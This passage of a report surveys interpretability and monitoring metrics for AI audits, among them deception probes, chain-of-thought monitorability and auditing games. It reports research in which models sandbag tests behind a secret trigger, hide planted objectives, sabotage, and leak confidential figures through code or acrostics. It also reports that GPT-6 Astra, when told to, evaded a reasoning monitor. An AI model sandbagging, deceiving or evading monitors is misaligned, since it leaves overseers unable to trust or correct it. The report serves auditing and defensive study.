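A method's final score for an article is the plain average of its group scores. For Article 86, SHAP scores 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, so its final score is 0.8, the highest of the ten. A method receives zero if it produces the wrong kind of explanation for the article. For instance, a method that only describes a model's general behaviour cannot explain an individual refusal.

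The legal analysis determines which properties count, but the Act contains none of the numerical weights. Oddly, a property the law partly requires counts for less than one that is merely preferable. Raising or lowering all the weights by up to 0.2 did not change the ranking. That isn't very reassuring for Article 86, because four of its five required properties have the same weight of 1.

Giving the three groups equal importance affects the ranking more. A method called Anchors comes second for Article 86 with 0.68, despite having the lowest possible rating for stability, a property the authors consider mandatory. Its short, simple rules make up for giving different explanations on different runs. If faithfulness counted twice as much as each of the other groups, Anchors would fall to fifth place. RuleSHAP is listed third with 0.67 but ties with DiCE and a method called CEM.

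The ratings are another weak point. ChatGPT drafted them, and every one was changed after being checked against the literature. The rankings were not tested with different ratings. Because the lowest rating is 1, dividing by 5 also gives a method 0.2 for a property it does not have at all. If the scale started at zero, LIME's score for Article 86 would be 0.25 instead of 0.40, but the order of the methods would stay the same.

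Sovrano and colleagues caution that the scores do not prove compliance, although they also write that a score can be read as "a percentage of regulatory alignment". Auditors would do better to follow the caution. They could use the list of properties as a checklist and treat the mandatory ones as minimum requirements, so that an explanation's sparsity could not make up for its instability.

### Circuit faithfulness

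SHAP and LIME treat the model as a black box, whereas a circuit is meant to explain what happens inside it. A circuit is a subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, that is thought to produce a particular behaviour. In a standard exercise, researchers give a language model sentences like "After Anna and Paul arrived, Paul handed the keys to" and look for the components that make it answer "Anna". They measure how much higher the model scores "Anna" than "Paul".

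To test a proposed circuit, researchers leave it running and replace the activations everywhere else, a procedure called ablation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) ÷ (full model − baseline)

The baseline is the result after ablating every component. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 3.0 points, the baseline is 0.5, and the circuit alone reaches 2.5:

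(2.5 − 0.5) ÷ (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8

The circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour that the ablation removed, which is a score of 0.8. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model. The score can exceed 1 if the excluded components pushed the model away from the right answer. The score is unreliable when the full model performs only slightly better than the baseline, because a tiny change in the circuit's result then changes the ratio a great deal.

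Sufficiency is a similar measure that doesn't subtract the baseline. In Barez and colleagues' version, it is the circuit's result divided by the full model's, or 2.5 ÷ 3.0 = 0.83. If the baseline were 2.0 instead of 0.5, sufficiency would still be 0.83, but faithfulness would fall to 0.5, because the ablated model would already achieve two-thirds of the full model's result.

Comprehensiveness, also called necessity, measures how much of the behaviour disappears when researchers ablate the circuit and keep everything else:

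comprehensiveness = 1 − (model without the circuit ÷ full model)

If the right name still leads by 0.9 points, the comprehensiveness score is 1 − 0.9 ÷ 3.0 = 0.7. A low score doesn't always mean the circuit is wrong, because models often have backup components that can do the same job. An auditor should report both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, along with the circuit's size, because a circuit that includes nearly the whole model will usually score well on both.

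The names of these measures vary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats necessity and completeness as the same thing, while Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for how much of a behaviour the identified components account for. An audit report should therefore print the formula next to the name. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and all 75 beat every random set. This comparison is a useful minimum test, but a fairly easy one to pass.

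Mueller and colleagues measure a circuit's faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot the results as a curve. The area under the curve is higher for methods that find components helpful to the task. A second score, the area between the curve and 1, is lower for methods whose circuits closely reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. The second score is usually more relevant to an audit, because the auditor wants to know what the model does rather than how well a part of it could perform.

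### What replaces the missing activations

A faithfulness score also depends on what researchers substitute for the ablated activations. They can use zeros, averages over many inputs, or activations from another input (resampling). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable changes in method often produce significantly different scores.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is also the better one. They measured faithfulness by comparing the output probabilities of the circuit and the full model. On most tasks, they counted a circuit as better if its answers more often matched the full model's on new inputs. Among circuits found by four automated methods on four tasks, the worse circuit scored as more faithful in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending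 on the method.

They also made their own pairs by editing circuits that researchers had already identified. In one task, the model has to complete a date with a later year, and the better circuit is the one that does so more often. Faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and in 53.4% with zeros, which is close to chance. In the pairs it misranked with zeros, the worse circuit gave a later year about 26 percentage points less often, on average, than the better one.

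This probably happens because the remaining components receive unnatural inputs after an ablation and behave differently. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original activations in 100 persistent cases, the preference switched to the better circuit in 96. Their measure of which circuit is better also uses resampling, so it is not completely neutral and may make zeros and averages look worse than they are. It still makes sense for an auditor to calculate faithfulness with all three replacements and to be wary of a circuit that does well with only one.

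### Reconstruction error and sparsity

An auditor looking for signs of deception needs to know what a model's activations represent. Individual units are hard to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features from a large dictionary. They hope each feature will stand for one recognisable concept, such as a city or a software bug.

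If h is the list of activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder produces an approximation ĥ:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a feature's fixed pattern, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Sparsity is the average number of features with an f above zero. If a dictionary has 16,000 features and 40 are active on average, a person could realistically examine those 40.

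Reconstruction error is the difference between h and ĥ. Barez and colleagues express it as a share of the activations' total variation:

unexplained variance = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − mean‖²

If an autoencoder has an average squared error of 2 and the data has a total variance of 20, the autoencoder leaves 10% of the variance unexplained. Using more features usually reduces the error but makes the result harder to interpret, so an auditor needs both the error and the number of features to judge the autoencoder.

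Even a small error can matter to the model. To find out, researchers feed ĥ back into the model in place of h and measure its loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next word. Loss recovery compares the result with the losses of the original model and of the model with those activations ablated:

loss recovery = (reconstructed − ablated) ÷ (original − ablated)

If the original loss is 2.0, the ablated loss is 8.0 and the reconstructed loss is 2.6, recovery is (2.6 − 8.0) ÷ (2.0 − 8.0) = 90%. This score is high mainly because ablation raises the loss so much. With the usual logarithmic loss, the 0.6 increase from the original to the reconstructed loss means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next word has fallen by about 45%. An auditor should therefore ask for all three losses as well as the percentage.

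None of these numbers measures whether the features match human concepts. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary units for locating the concepts a model uses in a task. A method trained on labelled examples did best. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) adds that a feature that seems to represent a concept may fail to activate in some cases where the concept is present. It recommends measuring how many known cases of the concept activate the feature. An auditor who reports that no deception feature was active should also report that figure for each such feature, and the share of variance the autoencoder left unexplained.

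### Probe accuracy and false alarms

Someone who already knows what to look for can use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build a deception probe, researchers collect honest and deceptive answers, record the activations for each, and fit weights w and a bias b to distinguish the two groups. For a new answer with activations h, the probe calculates w · h + b and flags the answer if the result is above a threshold.

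Lowering the threshold catches more deception but causes more false alarms, so researchers often fix the false-alarm rate and report the detection rate (the true-positive rate) at that level. For a 1% false-alarm rate, they choose the threshold that only 1% of honest answers exceed. With only 1,000 honest answers, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, so the true false-alarm rate could differ noticeably from 1%.

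Suppose a probe detects 95% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate, and an auditor runs it on a million answers of which 0.1% are deceptive:

- true alarms: 1,000 × 95% = 950
- false alarms: 999,000 × 1% = 9,990
- share of alarms that are right: 950 ÷ 10,940 = 8.7%

More than nine in ten alarms are false. If a person needed five minutes to check each one, the auditor would have to pay for about 900 hours of work. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095% with no drop in the detection rate.

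The same probe would look far better on a test set in which 10% of the answers were deceptive, because 91% of its alarms would be correct. A developer could truthfully publish that figure, but an auditor could learn little from it about ordinary use. Accuracy is an even worse measure, because the probe classifies about 99.0% of the million answers correctly, while a probe that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%.

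A single alarm from this probe is therefore a reason to check an answer, but it isn't evidence of deception. Lan and colleagues also warn that a probe can pick up information that is present in the activations but doesn't influence the answer, or a side effect of how researchers wrote the deceptive examples. They suggest repeating the exercise with scrambled labels, on which the probe should fail, and then altering the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

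### Altering an internal feature

In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another. If a component carries the information that causes a behaviour, copying its activations should bring the behaviour along. Barez and colleagues measure how much of it arrives:

recovery = (patched − reference) ÷ (target − reference)

For example, an auditor might want to know whether a feature makes a model agree with users who are wrong. The auditor measures how strongly the model favours agreeing over disagreeing. This score is −1 on neutral questions (the reference) and 3 on questions where the user insists on a false claim (the target). When the auditor copies the feature's activations from the target runs into the reference runs, the score rises to 2. Recovery is (2 − (−1)) ÷ (3 − (−1)) = 0.75, so the feature accounts for much of the behaviour.

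A feature may also affect behaviours other than the target. Specificity is the size of its effect on the target behaviour divided by the total size of its effects on all the behaviours tested, including the target. If altering a feature changes the target by 0.6 and each of two control behaviours by 0.1, its specificity is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. With ten such controls, the same feature would score 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.38, so auditors can compare specificity scores only if they use the same controls.

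An auditor could use the same approach to suppress a feature that seems to signal "this is a test" and see whether the model starts to misbehave. But a large change can push the activations far outside their normal range, and the model may then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the feature. To check for this, the auditor should also make random changes of the same size. If those have a similar effect, the effect probably isn't specific to the feature.

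### Whether an explanation helps people predict the model

An explanation can be accurate and still be useless to the person who has to oversee the system. Barez and colleagues measure its usefulness by asking people to predict what the model will do in new cases:

gain = correct predictions with the explanation − correct predictions without it

Suppose one group of volunteers predicts 60% of decisions correctly without explanations, and another predicts 72% with them, a gain of 12 percentage points. If each figure comes from 100 independent predictions, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 25 points, so the explanations may not have helped. With 400 predictions in each group, the interval would run from about 5.5 to 18.5 points.

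This is a better test than asking people whether they find an explanation convincing. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which domain experts based their trust on whether an explanation fitted what they already knew, not on whether it represented the model accurately. A doctor might approve of an explanation that mentions the right symptoms even if the model relied on the brand of the scanner. She would discover the mistake only when her predictions about scans from another hospital turned out wrong.

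The test suits Article 14 particularly well, because a person who cannot anticipate a system's errors will struggle to oversee it. The auditor should use difficult cases, including some that the model gets wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, a volunteer who works out the correct answer to each case will predict 95% of the model's outputs without understanding how it behaves.

### Monitorability of written reasoning

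Many frontier models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this reasoning is text rather than activations, an auditor can read it without any of the methods above. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from the chain of thought what the model is doing. There is usually far too much text for people to read, so developers generally use a second model as the monitor.

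The usual score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the simplest definition:

g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

G-mean² is the true-positive rate, the share of misconduct that the monitor flags, multiplied by the true-negative rate, the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flagged everything would have a true-positive rate of 1 but a g-mean² of 0. In one comparison reported in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), the detection rate rose by 11 percentage points, but g-mean² rose only from 0.486 to 0.496 because false alarms also increased.

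In many tests, researchers slip a hint into a question and ask whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the answer. A case counts as negative if the question has no hint, or if the model saw the hint but did not give the hinted answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) multiplies the true-negative rates for these two kinds of case and takes the square root of the product. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses only the rate for questions with a hint. If the true-negative rates are 0.9 without a hint and 0.6 with one, multiplying each paper's result by a true-positive rate of 0.8 gives 0.59 for the first and 0.48 for the second.

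The true-positive rate is uncertain in these tests because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer 20 times in 100 without the hint and 60 times in 100 with it. The hint caused about 40 of the 60 answers, but nobody knows which. If the monitor flags 40 of the 60, it may have found every answer the hint caused. Or it may have flagged the 20 the model would have given anyway and only 20 of the 40 the hint caused. The true-positive rate could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and more trials would not resolve this uncertainty. *Learning to Be Monitored* points out that the usual formula gives the upper limit, and it proposes reporting the lower limit too.

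### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor that read only the written reasoning had a lower average g-mean² for Astra than for Sol at most reasoning lengths. A monitor that also saw the model's actions generally did worse with Astra too.

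OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Sometimes Astra writes almost nothing. Much of the gap closes when both models reason at similar length, though in a few tests Astra gives a reason that appears unrelated to the planted hint that influenced its answer. The gap is especially wide when both models run at medium effort, because Astra then writes much less. An auditor should give that comparison more weight than the one at similar length, because customers choose an effort setting, not a reasoning length.

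Astra can also control what it writes more effectively. In one set of tests, users told the models to reason in a particular way, for instance by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

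OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests, and that it found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. These points bear on how dangerous the model is, but if a model behaves better and is also harder to monitor, an auditor has less evidence that the good behaviour is real.

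Monitorability scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with transparency. A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, both models secretly leaked the same confidential figures. Astra usually hid them in conspicuous blocks of code, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. OpenAI concluded that Astra had scored better because it was less able, rather than less inclined, to hide the leak.

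The company promises not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not published the limit. Fortune (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Kokotajlo feared that other companies might adopt designs that make models' reasoning harder to read, even if OpenAI went no further.

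A limit would give auditors their first numerical threshold for any of these metrics that they did not have to invent themselves. It would have to specify the formula, the tests, the effort setting and the monitor, because a developer could otherwise stay within the limit by changing one of them. For example, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor for Astra. If it used a more capable monitor for a new model next year, the score could rise even if that new model's reasoning were harder to read than Astra's.

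## How far interpretability results can be trusted in an audit

A metric with a precise formula can still miss real problems or give two competent analysts different answers. Researchers have tested for both failures, mostly on models in which they planted a flaw so that they could check the auditors' findings against a known answer.

### Searching for a planted objective

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden problem, and others try to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to pursue high scores from its training system and conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The same teams could not repeat the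 game to narrow that interval because they already knew the answer.

An AI agent can repeat an audit from scratch as often as necessary. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigated the same model using conversation, searches of the training data and interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, often because it fixed on an early hypothesis and stopped looking. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability and the training-data search were both key to finding the objective. But Anthropic had used this auditing game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on other models.

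AuditBench is a broader test, for which Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or with documents that described it. They also used a weaker and a stronger method of training the models not to confess.

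An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. These success rates overstate how useful the agent would be in an audit, because a report that listed one real problem and nine false ones would not be much use.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
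|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the audited model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% with one group of models, those that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With models that had the stronger training, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

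One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when asked about specific legislation. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in eight of 16 using a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which indicated what the agent should ask about. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with the helper model, which wrote texts for the tested model to continue.

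The poor results are partly due to the agent. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder revealed features related to competition problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about code. A human specialist might have recognized what the features meant. AuditBench therefore measures how well a particular agent uses a tool, and better agents could improve the results. The current results still give an auditor little reason to buy expensive access to activations before trying a wide range of prompts.

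An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a model has nothing to hide. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Suppose an auditor believes there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind, searches once with that success rate and finds nothing. If the search never raises a false alarm, the remaining chance is:

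(0.1 × 0.778) ÷ (0.1 × 0.778 + 0.9) = 8.0%

With the best tool's overall success rate of 58.0%, it would still be 4.5%.

Obvious problems are easier to find, even without internal tools. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A researcher who reviewed the results of about 2,100 automated test conversations identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because thousands of merely odd conversations obscured the few damning ones. This was the easy case, since Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide, but it is still a good reason for auditors to read the worst individual transcripts instead of relying on averages.

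### When a look inside adds something

A tool that examines a model's internals can seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish this apparent benefit from a real one. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts.

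An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly with different kinds of help:

| Help in addition to the ten decisions | Truthful explanation | No explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| What the model says when asked why | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
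| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Asking the model was the best method when it told the truth and the worst when it lied. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributed to the decision, helped in all three cases. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing made no reliable difference. Zhong and colleagues found that many of the less successful methods mostly detected which fact the model was reading, rather than whether that fact affected its decision.

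When a rule used four facts, no method, not even relevance patching, predicted more than about 61% of decisions, which is not far above guessing. Relevance patching was much better at showing which facts mattered than at recovering the exact rule. It could therefore help an auditor more in checking whether a lending model uses postcodes than in predicting which applicants the model will refuse.

Zhong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what any internal tool can add:

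gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

Here I is the information, in nats (a unit like the bit), that the tool provides about the model's next answer beyond what the auditor already knows from the model's earlier answers and explanations. If the auditor already knows everything the tool could reveal, I is zero and the tool cannot help. If I is 0.005, the tool can add at most five percentage points.

A similar pattern appears in models for clinical use. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of 163 models with a planted bias involving race, gender or age. An agent that could only question the models succeeded most often with those whose written reasoning openly mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). It found racial bias most easily and age bias least easily. Internal tools are most useful when a model's written reasoning omits its real reasons. That may become more common if other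 developers' models start to write as little reasoning as GPT-6 Astra sometimes does.

Researchers planted the flaws in all of these models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results can vary considerably with how the behaviour was planted, and that a tool that helps in these tests may not help with behaviour that arose naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted flaws are easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of the model.

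Much less evidence comes from commercial models. Anthropic says its investigator agent has found notable behaviours in real models, but the findings Anthropic published in its Claude 4 assessment came from a different agent, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel. In tests, that agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review many transcripts to identify them. Goodfire's work on model internals during training at OpenAI could provide better evidence if OpenAI lets it publish enough.

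### Deception probes and deliberate underperformance

Auditors would especially like a probe that reveals sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect it in a game organised by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless. Some models also had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors.

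The auditors began with transcripts, prompts and deception probes. They trained the probes on activations recorded while each model played an honest or a dishonest character. After up to 160 hours of work, they classified one model of the five correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and wrote that the only one fit for release was Cedar, which was sandbagging on most of the tests. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the auditors may have exaggerated their certainty. But they had based most of their judgements on prompting, and the probes would have served them somewhat better:

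| Model | What it did | What the probe showed |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of test | Clearly raised scores, a correct warning |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | No rise when it sandbagged |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | Many false alarms |
| Maple | Harmless, but switched languages | Raised scores, which disappeared with a larger comparison set |
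| Yew | Harmless copy of a smaller model | No raised scores comparable to Cedar's |

The first team was not allowed to train its models against the probes, so the false alarms on Baobab came from little more than a habit of speech. Detectors may also become less reliable when developers train models against them.

During the game, the auditors told each model to underperform and looked at whether its probe score rose. The score for the model Oak did not rise, so they correctly ignored the probe for that model. This check would be worth requiring in any audit that uses probes. It can't prove that a probe works, since a model may represent an instruction to underperform differently from its own tendency to do so. The game also included too few models to provide a detection rate that an auditor could quote.

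Fine-tuning worked better than the probes. The auditors trained Cedar on a single correct answer, and its scores rose so much that they recognised it as a sandbagger. The same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points, but they ran out of time to try it. They classified two of the five models correctly. Fine-tuning also raised Baobab's score on a difficult science test by ten points, which made this harmless model look like a sandbagger.

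That ambiguity matters less where a danger threshold depends on what a model can do, because the auditor can use the higher score either way. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging. But they warn that it may work less well when the underperformance comes from the model's own reasoning than when a planted trigger causes it.

### Whether two analysts reach the same conclusion

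A method that finds real problems is still hard to use in an audit if its results depend on who applies it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this dependence for circuits in GPT-2 small, using the task in which the model has to work out that Paul handed the keys to Anna.

Mahale identified seven choices an analyst has to make and took every option for them from published software. Before running the main experiment, he publicly registered an analysis plan with 18,480 combinations of options. One of the seven methods for finding circuits crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit explained as much of the behaviour as required. The remaining 7,561 produced a result.

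A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file under the EU AI Act. The statement gave the layers that contributed most (early, middle or late) and the size of the circuit (small, medium or large), so there were nine possible statements.

The flip rate is the probability that two different combinations, chosen at random, lead to different statements. If N combinations give a result and n of them produce a particular statement, then:

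flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

The sum runs over all the statements. Suppose ten analysts examine a model. Six attribute a behaviour to early layers, and four attribute it to late layers. The flip rate is 1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) ÷ (10 × 9), or about 53%.

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 72.5% to 73.8%. The highest possible rate with nine statements is about 89%, which occurs when all nine are equally common. The most common statement, with 41.1% of results, attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, with 28.5%, attributed it to a small circuit mainly in the late layers. A regulator who received both would have incompatible explanations of how the same model does the same task.

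Agreeing on any one of the seven choices helps only a little:

| Choice | Options | Flip rate if every analyst chooses the same option |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces the ablated activations | 7 | 70.1% |
| Method for finding the circuit | 7, of which 6 worked | 70.2% |
| Threshold that determines its size | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to alter the example sentences | 4 | 70.9% |
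| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

A standards body could easily standardise the wrong choice. The choices of what replaces the ablated activations and how to alter the sentences together explain most of the variation in circuit size, but standardising either one hardly changes how often the statements differ.

Circuit size matters more than any single setting. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% he had set in advance as the threshold for a serious problem. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections always produced the same statement. A person could read only the smaller circuits, and at each of those sizes the flip rate for the full statement was between 34% and 58%.

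Mahale tested a possible objection, that different circuits may be interchangeable descriptions of the same mechanism, by checking whether pairs of circuits succeeded on the same examples. The pairs agreed about 60% of the time, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each circuit was right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.015. The median pair also shared only 4% of its connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which varied the inputs, did find something like interchangeable circuits.

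These results come from a single-author preprint and cover one task on one small model, which OpenAI released in 2019. Mahale registered a plan to repeat the experiment on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the preprint came out in August. The flip rate could be higher or lower for a frontier model.

Real analysts might also disagree more or less often than the 73.2% flip rate suggests. Slightly more than half of the surviving results used the same metric, because the other three metrics rejected most circuits. The experiment also weights every published option equally, though experienced analysts might avoid some. Mahale's software lacked at least one other defensible method, and results from that method might have matched the most common statement and reduced the flip rate. The omission therefore doesn't support his claim that the figure is a lower bound.

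### A rule for accepting an explanation

Mahale proposes that a regulator accept a statement only if enough of the defensible analyses support it:

share of the commonest statement ≥ 1 − α

The tolerance, α, is the share of analyses that the regulator will accept producing a different statement from the most common one. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of analyses must produce the same statement. In the experiment, only 41.1% produced the most common statement. Mahale also tried a simpler kind of statement, meant for people affected by a decision, that had only two possible versions. The more common version appeared in 72.9% of analyses, which is also below the required 80%.

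The rule doesn't require a regulator to decide which method is right, which helps when several countries are involved. But a 20% tolerance still lets auditors disagree often. If exactly 80% of analyses agree, two auditors who each choose one at random will disagree 32% to 36% of the time. With a 5% tolerance, they will disagree about 10% of the time, which is a more sensible target for a report that has to convince a foreign regulator.

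A developer could also pass without a good explanation. Under Mahale's protocol, whoever files the statement declares which analyses count as defensible, so a developer could leave out any that give a different result. It could also choose circuits with 10,000 connections, which always led to the same statement. Random sets of 10,000 connections did too, because they touch every component of the model. An independent body should therefore set the list of analyses and require a better result than random circuits of the same size give.

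By that standard, Mahale's circuits did contain real information. At equal size, their flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random sets of connections. Without the correction for size, the circuits looked less stable than the random sets, but this was an artefact of the largest ones. Mahale concludes that the weight of interpretability evidence has to be measured, not that the evidence is worthless.

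An unstable result can still be useful as a lead. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent used interpretability to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by questioning the model. This didn't require agreement on how the model represented bottled water, because the final evidence was the model's answers. But a bad lead can waste time. In AuditBench, models altered to be more honest often reported problems they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

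### Guidelines for interpretability evidence

Interpretability researchers have also called for common standards. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performed the same task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their different methods prevented a direct comparison. An auditor who had read only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt its conclusion.

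Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticism, much of which now gets lost in chat servers and social media threads. Experts would turn the lessons into guidelines for auditors. Each claim would also have a record of the experiments and assumptions behind it, so that an auditor could see what else was in doubt if one of them failed. Their preliminary guidelines already cover several common problems:

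- test an explanation on new and altered inputs, in case it fits only the original examples;
- use all the data or a random part of it, and report the failures;
- apply the method to a random model, where it ought to find nothing.

Biology has a precedent in MIAME, a standard that specifies what researchers must report about certain gene experiments so that others can interpret and reproduce them. A similar standard for interpretability results would be a realistic first step for cross-border audits, because countries could agree on what a report must contain before they agree on the best method.

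Barez and colleagues propose a more unified framework, which evaluates interpretability claims along five dimensions and combines the results in a single protocol. Lan and colleagues are more cautious about checklists. They want guidelines to set minimum requirements and say that an auditing system should not be trusted until people have tested and refined it in practice. Regulators should take this caution seriously, because requiring a particular circuit method in 2027 could commit several countries to one that fails on the next generation of models. They could, however, safely require developers to disclose the seven choices in Mahale's study.

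### What a regulator could accept

The evidence supports narrow claims about a particular measurement much better than broad claims about a model:

| Claim | Value of interpretability evidence | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer accurately published the result of an internal test | Sufficient alone if the auditor repeats the test on the same model | Nothing for this claim |
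| Suppressing a feature changes the model's answers on a stated set of questions | Sufficient alone if random changes of the same size have less effect | Nothing for this claim |
| A lending model does not rely on postcodes | Useful with other evidence | Tests that change only the postcode, or data closely linked to it |
| A model showed its full ability on a weapons test | Useful with other evidence | Fine-tuning and repeated tests |
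| A probe catches misconduct in a live service | Useful with other evidence | Confirmed cases from real use, the false-alarm rate and proof that the probe was running |
| The developer's explanation of how its model makes decisions is correct | Useful with other evidence | Agreement between analysts and successful predictions of new decisions |
| The model has no hidden objective | Not sufficient, even with the other methods available | A description of the search and how often it finds planted objectives |
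| The developer followed its safety framework | Little or none for most commitments | Dated records, interviews and tests of controls |

The last claim is the one an Illinois auditor has to assess. Interpretability evidence would matter to that assessment mainly if the developer's framework committed it to an internal test or used one to justify a release. White-box access at a higher AI Assurance Level lets auditors investigate more, but it doesn't make their interpretability methods more reliable.

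If regulators in several countries wanted to use the same interpretability result, they would have to settle at least the following before anyone saw it:

1. **The claim.** They need its exact wording, the program that converts measurements into it, and the result that would count against it.
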